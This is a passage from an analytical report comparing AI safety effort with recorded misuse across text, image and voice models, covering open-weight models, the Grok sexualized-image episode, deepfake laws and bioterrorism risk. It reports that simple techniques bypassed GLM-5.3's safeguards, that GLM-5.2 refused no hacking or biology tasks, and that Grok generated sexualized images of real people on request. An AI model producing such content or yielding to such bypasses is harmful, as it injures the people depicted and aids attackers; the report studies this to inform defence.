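| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
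| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates differ partly because of timing. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The estimates also depend on the test. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the larger gap on secret tests may be more accurate. All the estimates put the gap at less than a year, and AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

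Once an open model catches up, little may prevent its misuse. Barry's estimate is based on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from Z.AI, the company that co-wrote the risk framework for open-weight models described earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but an independent test of the previous version also found weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another experiment, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000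 each, before users had received the fixes.

The most capable open text models are generally too large for a home computer, so many people use them through companies that rent out computing power. Those companies could filter requests and watch for abuse, as Runware could with image models. The models' size also gives defenders a little extra time before equally capable models can run at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

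The gap offers almost no protection against ordinary fraud. A scammer can write a convincing fake bank email with a model that runs on a laptop and doesn't need the latest one. For fraud, open text models are much like open image models, because the safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude stop only the scammers who don't bother to switch to an open model.

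## Setting effort against harm and testing whether visibility explains the gap

An effort-to-harm ratio needs a count of harm and a count of effort for the same cell of the grid, and no cell has both. The best evidence for each cell is:

| Cell | Harm | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted text | Providers' reports of scams, hacking and influence campaigns, with no total | Most published safety tests; refusal training, filters and account monitoring |
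| Open-weight text | A few known cases, such as malware that used Qwen | Refusal training, which users can undo |
| Hosted image and video | About 3 million sexualized images from Grok in 11 days | Filters on some services and a few consent checks |
| Open-weight image and video | 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai; nudify sites with millions of visitors | Training-data filtering by 2 of 10 video developers |
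| Hosted voice | No separate count | A consent statement that was difficult to fake, at 1 of 6 services |
| Open-weight voice | No separate count | No count |

Open-weight voice has no usable data on effort or harm, and open-weight text has very little. The $5 million that Americans reported losing to family emergency scams can't be divided between hosted and open-weight voice models. The count for hosted images is large mainly because Grok posted its pictures in public, where researchers could count them. We can therefore calculate a ratio between effort and harm for each modality, but not separately for hosted and open-weight models.

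### Ratios for 2023

Two counts cover roughly the same period. Rauh and colleagues counted safety tests up to December 2023, and Marchal and colleagues' misuse cases run from January 2023 to March 2024. Of the 207 tests that evaluate text, images, audio or video, 173 evaluate text. Dividing the effort shares by the harm shares gives:

| Output | Effort share | Harm share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
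| Text | 84% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Image | 16% | 33% | 0.5 |
| Audio | 0.5% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Video | 0% | 17% | 0 |

Text's share of the testing was almost three times its share of the recorded misuse, while images' share of the testing was about half their share of the misuse. The ratio for audio is based on a single test, and a second would have doubled it but left it close to zero. Counting only the 14 tests of malicious use changes the ratios little, to 2.6 for text, 0.6 for images and 0 for the other two.

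Changing the measure of harm has a much larger effect, as the ratio for text shows:

| What changes | Text's effort share | Text's harm share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Leave out scaling, copyright infringement and counterfeiting | 84% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Use the AI frauds recorded in 2025 | 84% | 19% | 4.4 |
| Use the same frauds and the tasks in Jiang and colleagues' 2026 test suite | 44% | 19% | 2.3 |
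| Assume people notice synthetic media six times as often as text | 84% | 72% | 1.2 |
| Count dollars, and assume AI-written messages played a part in half of the other investment losses | 84% | 86% | 1.0 |

The two rows for 2025 count every fraud without a deepfake as text, which is only roughly true. The row in dollars also assumes that fake video accounted for all $632 million of AI-related investment losses, and it leaves out sexual images, whose harm isn't measured in dollars. Counting victims would probably push the ratio for text back up, because the surveys imply a larger share of adult victims for deepfake pornography (2.2%) than for scams thought to involve AI (0.7%). But those surveys cover different countries and lengths of time, so dividing one by the other would mean little.

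The detection problem can be turned into a test of how strong the mismatch is. Let k be the number of times likelier people are to notice misuse of images, audio or video than misuse of text. Marchal and colleagues' 78 links to text then stand for 78k, and the other modalities have 180 links between them, 86 of which are for images:

image harm share = 86 ÷ (180 + 78k)

This equals images' 16% share of effort when k is about 4.6. If people notice synthetic media more than 4.6 times as often, images received a larger share of testing than their share of harm. Text reaches a ratio of 1 when k is about 12, and even then the ratio for audio is only 0.1. Nobody has measured k, so the shortfall for images is uncertain, but the shortfall for voice is much harder to attribute to visibility. Harm counts can also be wrong because they reflect what is easy to detect, as Amazon's million mistaken reports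 did.

Comparing tests and incidents from different years can make a poor match look good. Images, audio and video together received 16% of the tests. Deepfakes made up 17% of all incidents from 2014 to mid-2025, so the ratio of test share to incident share is about 1. In 2025 alone they made up 52% of incidents, which lowers the ratio to 0.3. Both ratios are crude, because many of the other incidents have nothing to do with generated text.

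### Signs of newer effort

Safety testing of image generators has clearly grown since 2023, but its share of all testing may not have, because text has gained tests too. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, cites 14 earlier works on testing or attacking such systems, 11 of them dated 2024 or later. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code and using software. Most of the agents' output is text in the broad sense.

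For open-weight models, the broadest evidence of effort comes from model cards, the pages where developers describe their models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 cards from the model hub Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the unedited template. In total, 9,668 cards, or 2%, had any real information about risks.

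Rao and colleagues then compared the risks mentioned on the cards with the harms in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, a ratio of about 0.2. It made up 17% of the risks that academic researchers described, a ratio of about 0.8. These ratios compare misuse with other kinds of risk, so they don't rank the modalities. Writing a sentence on a model card takes very little effort. If developers of open models seldom do even that for misuse, they probably aren't doing much of the harder work on it either.

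About 17% of the risks on the cards concerned outputs other than text, as did 16% of safety tests in 2023. Language models made up 62% of the models on the hub, so these shares alone don't show neglect.

### What each kind of visibility predicts

The uneven ratios fit the claim that visibility drives effort, but the two kinds of visibility would lead to different priorities. If product visibility matters most, companies and researchers would concentrate on popular chatbots, whatever harm those chatbots do. They would focus instead on fake nudes, celebrity videos and cloned voices, which outsiders can often recognize as AI-generated, and neglect phishing emails if harm visibility matters more.

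| Evidence | Product visibility predicts | Harm visibility predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests in 2023 | Mostly text | Mostly images, video and voice | 84% text |
| Voice cloning after the fake Biden robocall | Little protection, because few people use these services | Strong protection | Blocks on famous voices, but mostly weak consent checks |
| Scam messages from chatbots | Strong protection | Weak protection | Modest protection |

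The distribution of tests is strong evidence against the idea that safety effort follows the visibility of harm. It fits the idea that effort follows the visibility of products, which is close to Rauh and colleagues' explanation. The evidence on voice is mixed, because the robocall seems to have led to protection only for the kind of victim who made the news.

Different pressures may also shape tests and safeguards. A researcher can choose a topic years before the public becomes interested in it, while a company facing a scandal has to address whatever people are angry about. The visibility of a harm could therefore have little influence on testing but a large influence on emergency repairs.

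### Grok on X and in its own app

Grok is the best case for testing whether visibility explains the gap because its results were much more visible on X than on its own website and app. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. On the website and app, results were private by default.

xAI rolled out image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the surge to December 31, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

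Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual, and one repeated its count after X had added restrictions:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
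| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) | January 13 to 14 | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the images Grok had produced on X over 11 days. Using AI to help sort them, it classified 12,995 as sexualized, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. It then applied that share to its total of about 4.6 million images:

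12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3 million

With such a large sample, sampling error changes the estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise. The center found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

The definition of "sexualized" matters far more. The center counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a cautious figure. Bouchaud, who did the first study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, had Google's Gemini label the images and then checked 100 by hand. By all three estimates, Grok was producing these images in very large numbers, although a picture of someone in a bikini is less severe than a fake nude.

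These labels can't show whether the person in a picture agreed to it. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in its incident monitor, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, but the center's sample can't establish that. Other evidence suggests that many of them were. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies calling on Grok for any purpose were under someone else's post. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so a list of protected celebrities would have helped few of the people depicted.

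X first limited image generation to paying users, on January 8 or 9. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), verified users made 22% of the images before this change and virtually all of them afterward. On January 14, X added technical restrictions on editing images to undress people, The Independent reported. By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. Malaysia and Indonesia had also banned access on January 11, according to Futurism.

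The share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half to under 10%. The number of such images must have fallen even further, because limiting access to paying users had also greatly reduced the total. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, though it largely refused requests for bikinis.

The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's website or app. AI Forensics found that people could make far more explicit images there than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts, and on January 19 it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors.

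The same company owned all these surfaces, so a general indifference to safety can't explain the difference between them. As the visibility explanation predicts, the company added more protection where everyone could see the harm and less where the output was worse but private.

The difference between X and the app has other possible explanations, though. A fake picture posted under a woman's own photo reaches her friends and followers, which adds to the harm, so a company that cared only about victims might also have started with X. X was also the more visible product, and governments were threatening it in particular. The company may also have had a commercial reason to leave the app alone. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, and Virginia's attorney general alleges that they removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. The company replied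 that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and that it reports offenders to the police.

A later event separates visibility from harm better. In June 2026 WIRED searched hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). They disappeared soon after WIRED asked about them. The images were just as harmful the day before, so xAI was probably responding to the attention. The response was small, though, because deleting some links doesn't stop people from making new images.

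Other evidence from June counts against the idea that the company was only responding to headlines. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users on deepfake forums were complaining about them. If the filters still worked five months after the scandal, the company had made a lasting change. But Grok still lagged behind most of its competitors, since ChatGPT and Meta AI blocked WIRED's test prompts and Gemini gave mixed results. Canada's privacy commissioner also concluded that the company hadn't shown its new safeguards were effective.

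Visibility also depends on what a company lets outsiders see. Researchers could sample the pictures on X because Grok posted them publicly, but nobody could similarly sample what people made in the app. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem there extends well beyond Grok and that X blocked the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's research into it.

### Other reasons to work on text

Even if nobody cared about visibility, text could receive the most safety work, partly because it has many users. A safeguard on a popular chatbot protects more people from misuse than the same safeguard on a small voice service. The effect of user numbers is hard to separate from that of product visibility because popular products are usually visible. But if product visibility alone guided researchers, they would test chatbots through the chat page, which most people use, whereas they mostly test through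 a programming interface.

They use the interface because a program can send it thousands of questions and score the answers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities, found that 93.8% of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of AI ethics papers. About 1% of the safety papers studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems in use. Strauss and colleagues similarly found that AI companies' published research increasingly concerned work done before release. Products already in use are the most visible, so neither kind of visibility explains this pattern well.

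Automated testing works better for text. In 2023, language models could already write test questions and grade the answers, but Rauh and colleagues found that such work was limited to text. Automated grading of video remains unreliable. When Jiang and colleagues had three AI models judge the same videos, the models labeled 39%, 49% and 58% of them harmful. A team that needs a dependable score quickly therefore has good reason to test text instead.

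Ease of testing doesn't fully explain the gap, because running text tests on transcripts of speech would have been easy, yet hardly anyone had done it by the end of 2023. The preference for automated tests can also steer effort away from useful measures in every modality. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, recommends age checks and verifying the consent of people who appear in images. Services have to build these measures in, and testing a model alone can't show whether they work.

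The other two explanations, agents and catastrophic risks, fit recent years better than earlier ones. Companies want agents to handle email, payments and code, which gives them a strong commercial reason to make agents safe. But the 40 agent benchmarks start in April 2023, when text already dominated testing that went back to 2018. Fear of catastrophe explains little of that early testing, since far more of it concerned bias and toxic language than malicious use of any kind.

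By 2025, the fear of catastrophe was much more influential, as developers' safety frameworks and system cards show. Popularity and ease of testing therefore probably mattered more to text's lead at first, while concerns about agents and weapons probably mattered more later. No study has separated these causes, so any percentage assigned to each would be a guess.

### Effort without visible harm, and visible harm without effort

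Work on weapons is the clearest evidence against the claim that safety effort follows visible harm. Nobody has seen a novice make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, yet Anthropic accepted a considerable increase in computing to run classifiers that guard against it. Few companies have described devoting comparable resources to stopping phishing, which happens every day.

It is simpler to accept that expected severity can drive effort without any visible victims than to call biological weapons visible because experts and politicians constantly talk about them. If being discussed makes a risk visible, then every risk a company works on is visible, since the company itself discusses it, and the claim that visibility explains the gap becomes almost impossible to test.

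Sexual deepfakes are the opposite case, because they were highly visible for years before companies and governments took strong action. At its peak in 2023, the forum MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. The AI Incident Database's *Image generation technology* records that fake sexual images of Taylor Swift received over 45 million views on X in January 2024 before they were removed. Almost two years later, X let its own chatbot digitally undress people on request.

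The visibility of harm may matter, but these cases suggest that it isn't enough by itself. The public also needs to know whom to blame. The Swift images came from a Telegram group and reached X through its users, so several companies could each say that the problem lay elsewhere. With Grok, the company's own account posted the pictures. Attribution would also help explain why developers of open models feel so little pressure, since a victim rarely learns which model produced an image. Because this explanation comes from the same cases it fits, it still needs to be tested on new ones.

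### Two laws against sexual deepfakes

Laws are a further test, because legislators might respond to visible harm even when developers don't. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, five months after the Swift images, and promoted it with the story of a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes from ordinary photos.

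The European Union's ban is more closely linked to a scandal. The European Commission's proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025 did not include a ban on nudification, and lawmakers added one after the events on X. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The timing fits the idea that law follows visible harm, and no comparable law appeared for AI-written phishing. But existing law is another reason for that difference. Fraud was already a crime whether or not the criminal used a chatbot, while in many places it was legal to make or share a fake nude of an adult. Legislators had a much larger gap to fill for sexual deepfakes than for fraud, so they might have passed the same laws without any scandal, though probably later.

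Neither law does much about open-weight models themselves. The Take It Down Act covers people who publish images and platforms that host them. It doesn't require anything of image model developers, and it doesn't cover a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate but shows it to nobody.

The EU ban applies earlier, from the sale of the AI system onward. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

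A nudify website counts as an AI system even if it runs on an open-weight model, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to banned practices. But the Act doesn't count a model as a system until someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, so a file of weights on a hub may fall outside the ban. A boy using a model at home may also fall outside it, because the Act exempts purely personal use from the duties it places on users. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that systems sold in the EU need adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection. Both are much easier to maintain on a hosted service.

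The ban may also miss many of the images that made Grok notorious. It refers to "intimate parts", which a bikini covers, so an edited photo that puts a woman in one might be legal unless it also shows sexual activity. The Take It Down Act has a similar limit, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has barely begun. On the afternoon of December 2, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The leading sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. One day is too soon to call the ban a failure, and one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent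 nudify tools from spreading. Those companies have offices in Europe and a lot to lose from a fine of 7% of revenue, while the operator of a nudify site may have no office there and little to lose.

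## Deciding whether a mismatch is a mistake

Effort can be badly out of proportion to harm and still be well allocated. A safeguard that barely works deserves little effort however serious the harm, and a type of model that already has good safeguards may gain little from more. To call an allocation a mistake, an assessor has to show that the next unit of effort would prevent more harm elsewhere.

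### What the next unit of effort prevents

A simple formula makes this precise. Let H be the harm that a surface would cause without safeguards, x the units of effort spent on it, and k a number for how well that effort works:

harm left = H × exp(−k × x)

With k at 0.10, each unit of effort removes nearly 10% of the remaining harm. With k at 0.02, it removes about 2%. The slope of this curve gives the rate at which a little more effort prevents harm:

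k × H × exp(−k × x)

Suppose this rate is 3 for a chat page and 1 for an image app. Moving a little effort from the app to the chat page prevents three times as much harm as it lets through. The move also lowers the chat page's rate and raises the app's, so shifting effort keeps reducing total harm until the two rates are equal. Total harm is lowest when the rate, k × H × exp(−k × x), is the same on every surface that gets effort. A surface should get none if its first unit of effort would prevent less harm than this shared rate.

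Take two surfaces that would each cause 60 units of harm, with k at 0.10 for a hosted service and 0.02 for an open-weight model, and a budget of 20 units of effort. All these numbers are invented. If x is the effort on the hosted service, the rule gives:

0.10 × 60 × exp(−0.10 × x) = 0.02 × 60 × exp(−0.02 × (20 − x))

Taking logarithms gives x = (ln 5 + 0.4) ÷ 0.12, or about 16.7. That leaves 3.3 for the open-weight model.

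| Split (hosted, open-weight) | Harm left on hosted | Harm left on open-weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 22.1 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| 20, 0 | 8.1 | 60.0 | 68.1 |
| 16.7, 3.3 | 11.2 | 56.2 | 67.5 |

An equal split looks fair, since the two surfaces started with equal harm, but it leaves more harm than ignoring the open-weight model altogether.

The best split here minimizes harm for the given budget and safeguards, but an assessor who compared effort with harm would probably call it a serious mistake. Real harm counts include only the harm that safeguards failed to stop. Under this split, the open-weight model receives 16% of the effort and accounts for 83% of the remaining harm. Its effort-to-harm ratio is 0.2, compared with 5 for the hosted service.

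The best split also depends on the size of the budget. The hosted service should get all of the first 16 units, because until then its rate stays above 1.2, the starting rate for the open-weight model. After that, five-sixths of each additional unit should go to the open-weight model. So most of the next increase can belong elsewhere even if it was right to spend most of the money so far on hosted services.

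### When a better safeguard appears

Now suppose someone invents a cheap safeguard for open-weight models, which raises their k. The best split changes considerably:

| k for the open-weight model | Best split (hosted, open-weight) | Total harm left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20, 0 | 68.1 |
| 0.02 | 16.7, 3.3 | 67.5 |
| 0.06 | 10.7, 9.3 | 54.9 |
| 0.10 | 10, 10 | 44.1 |
| 0.20 | 11.0, 9.0 | 29.9 |

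An allocation that was right can become a mistake without anyone changing it. If k rises to 0.06 and nobody moves any effort, 60.6 units of harm remain instead of 54.9. In the last row, the open-weight model's share falls slightly because the safeguard is now effective enough to need less effort.

Nobody has measured k for any real surface. A test can show how much a safeguard reduces misuse, but estimating k also requires the safeguard's cost, which can fall quickly. The research version of Anthropic's text classifiers needed about 24% more computing power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says the classifiers account for close to 5% of the computing used to run some of its released models. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but a drop of that size would justify the same protection against much less serious harms.

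Even without a value for k, a surface with almost no safeguards deserves attention, because the first units of effort prevent the most harm. By this reasoning, hosted voice cloning is the mismatch most likely to be a mistake, since most of the services Consumer Reports examined could copy the consent statement that one of them already used. The main uncertainty is how many abusers would switch to an open-weight voice model.

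### Blocked users who succeed elsewhere

If 40% of blocked users succeed with another tool, blocking 1,000 harmful acts prevents only 600:

acts prevented = acts blocked × (1 − share who succeed elsewhere)

If 40% of blocked acts move elsewhere, a safeguard that costs $60 per blocked act costs $100 per prevented act. In the example with two surfaces, that rate of displacement from the hosted service would shift the best split from 16.7 for the hosted service and 3.3 for the open-weight model to about 12.5 and 7.5. The whole budget should go to the open-weight model only if displacement exceeds about 87%.

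The best evidence on displacement for sexual deepfakes comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, the largest forum for them. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and the forum shut down a week later, saying that a critical service provider had dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites. For each section devoted to fakes, they estimated what would have happened without the vote and the shutdown, using a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections. That average had closely tracked the fakes section before the two events.

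| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, since users are anonymous |

(The researchers withheld two of the sites' names to avoid sending them visitors.) Each increase was larger than any they found by running the same analysis on sections the events shouldn't have affected. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change.

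Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one site to another. Their figures are clear evidence against a fall in activity, but weaker evidence that it moved. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week, so most of the increase probably came from something other than relocated users. Image and video generators were improving throughout 2025, which would have raised activity in the AI sections but not in the comparison sections. The rise on Website A also began in March, before either event. The study ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images on request.

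The study therefore gives no displacement rate, which would require following the same users. An earlier move is easier to trace. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that many members of Reddit's main deepfake community went to MrDeepfakes after Reddit banned the community in February 2018.

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular situation. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations, while crime also fell beyond the target in 27%. Displacement is probably more common online, because someone refused by one nudify app only has to search for another, whereas a burglar who moves to another town has to travel and learn the streets. Still, the evidence on friction for open-weight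 models suggests that online displacement is well short of complete.

Counting prevented acts also leaves out some benefits of safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards at major companies keep abusive tools from seeming normal and help the law distinguish people who deliberately bypass a safeguard from those who never encountered one.

### Rare catastrophes

Past harm is a poor guide to dangers that would be rare but enormous. The usual measure for these is expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. If an epidemic that would kill one million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, its expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. At 1 in 100 the expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 10.

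*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this to epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try in a given year, their chance of escaping detection, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the likely deaths. He then imagines AI that lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. Without new safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year.

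For comparison, the Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud costs Americans $6.3 billion a year. The bioterrorism figure is 16 times higher, although nobody has carried out such an attack with AI. (It also covers the whole world, while the fraud figure covers one country.)

This result depends heavily on how much AI adds to the yearly risk. The two costs would be equal if it added about 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.85, and informed people disagree about the risk by more than that. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1%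 or more. The low answers put the entire risk, with or without AI, at no more than a tenth of the break-even figure, while the high ones leave plenty of room for the risk AI adds to outweigh fraud.

Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths. Because the range extends much further above the central estimate of 14,000 than below it, the average is probably several times higher. Anyone who wants to minimize expected deaths should use the average, so the uncertainty is a reason for more caution.

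Experiments can narrow the disagreement a little. Parry and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All had internet access, and half also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. After learning the result, they lowered their median forecast for the 2028 outbreak to 0.2%. They said their median would be 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Today's models are much more capable than those in the trial, so its result is weak reassurance about them.

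In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several specified abilities.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

Amodei is the most prominent person to argue that companies should give biological misuse special priority. In his view, few people have ever had both the skill and the wish to release a plague, and AI could give the skill to people who have only the wish. Such an attack could kill millions and would spread faster than governments could respond, and the motive "only has to materialize once". Amodei worries less about hacking because it is less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

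Amodei also discusses the strong objection that the people most inclined to mass violence may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, even with an AI guiding them. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he considers a lack of patience too flimsy a protection to rely on over several years.

That is a good case for taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the next unit of effort should go into text models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether an AI system can be misused for a weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose. That means the protection is only as good as the choices of the least careful developer with a capable enough model. Rescorla concludes that defenses will largely have to be physical, such as restricting materials and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei cites an MIT study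 in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, so these checks could improve a lot. Even if Righetti's estimate is right, a dollar spent on screening DNA orders might reduce the risk more than one spent on another text filter.

### The case for present victims

Strauss and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that AI companies "severely neglect" all kinds of harm from products already in use, from medical errors to misinformation. The complaint is stronger for sexual deepfakes because most of the people in them are women and girls. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes consequences ranging from a minor nuisance to suicide or murder, depending on the victim's circumstances and culture.

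Most of the people at risk are also not famous. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's adult requests section and found that 86% asked for someone to make a sexual fake. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

There are three separate objections here, and the formula can express each. The first is that these harms are certain, so they need no discount for probability. The second is that official counts miss most of the victims, which makes H too small. The third is that the formula is unfair because it ignores who suffers the harm, and one can reasonably give extra weight to harm that keeps falling on the same group. In the example with two surfaces, doubling the weight on harm from the open-weight model would raise its share of the budget from 3.3 to 9.0. Discovering that the counts had missed half of that harm would have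 the same effect.

Comparing these harms with an epidemic requires a judgment about how bad each one is, which data can't settle. UNICEF and its partners estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had become victims of sexual deepfakes within a year. That is 100 children for each of Righetti's 12,000 additional expected deaths. Someone who thinks such abuse is on average more than a hundredth as bad as a death should rank it as the greater harm, before allowing for the uncertainty in both numbers. Many people will refuse to make that comparison, but companies and governments make it whenever they set a budget, and they seldom say what ratio they used.

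The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Amodei criticizes some AI companies for "disturbing negligence" over the sexualization of children and doubts that they will handle more advanced dangers any better. On that view, a company's safeguards against fake nudes are also evidence of whether it can be trusted to handle those dangers.

### Whether there is one budget

Often nobody can move effort from one surface to another, though the calculation so far has assumed that one person can. The money Anthropic spends on guarding against weapons would not otherwise have gone to protecting people from nudify apps, and Civitai's moderators can't stop a ransom call. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* lists search engines among the technologies behind sexual deepfakes because they lead people to nudify apps. A search company could demote those sites without taking any engineers away from work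 on preventing biological weapons.

The rule of equal rates applies directly where one organization divides shared resources. OpenAI, Google and xAI each offer both text and image generation, and decide how to divide their staff between them. Research funders choose which topics to support, and legislators choose how to use their limited time. For other companies, it is better to ask whether each one does enough about the harm from its own product.

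The formula shows why safety effort may not match harm even where nothing is misallocated. Suppose that a unit of effort costs as much as a unit of harm. Society would want the owner of the hosted service in the example to spend about 18 units, which would leave 10 units of harm. But if the owner bears only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would stop after about 4 units and leave 40. Society would want the developer of the open-weight model to spend about 9 units, but if it too bears a quarter of the harm, it would spend nothing. Both companies would do too little, and moving effort from one to the other would not fix this.

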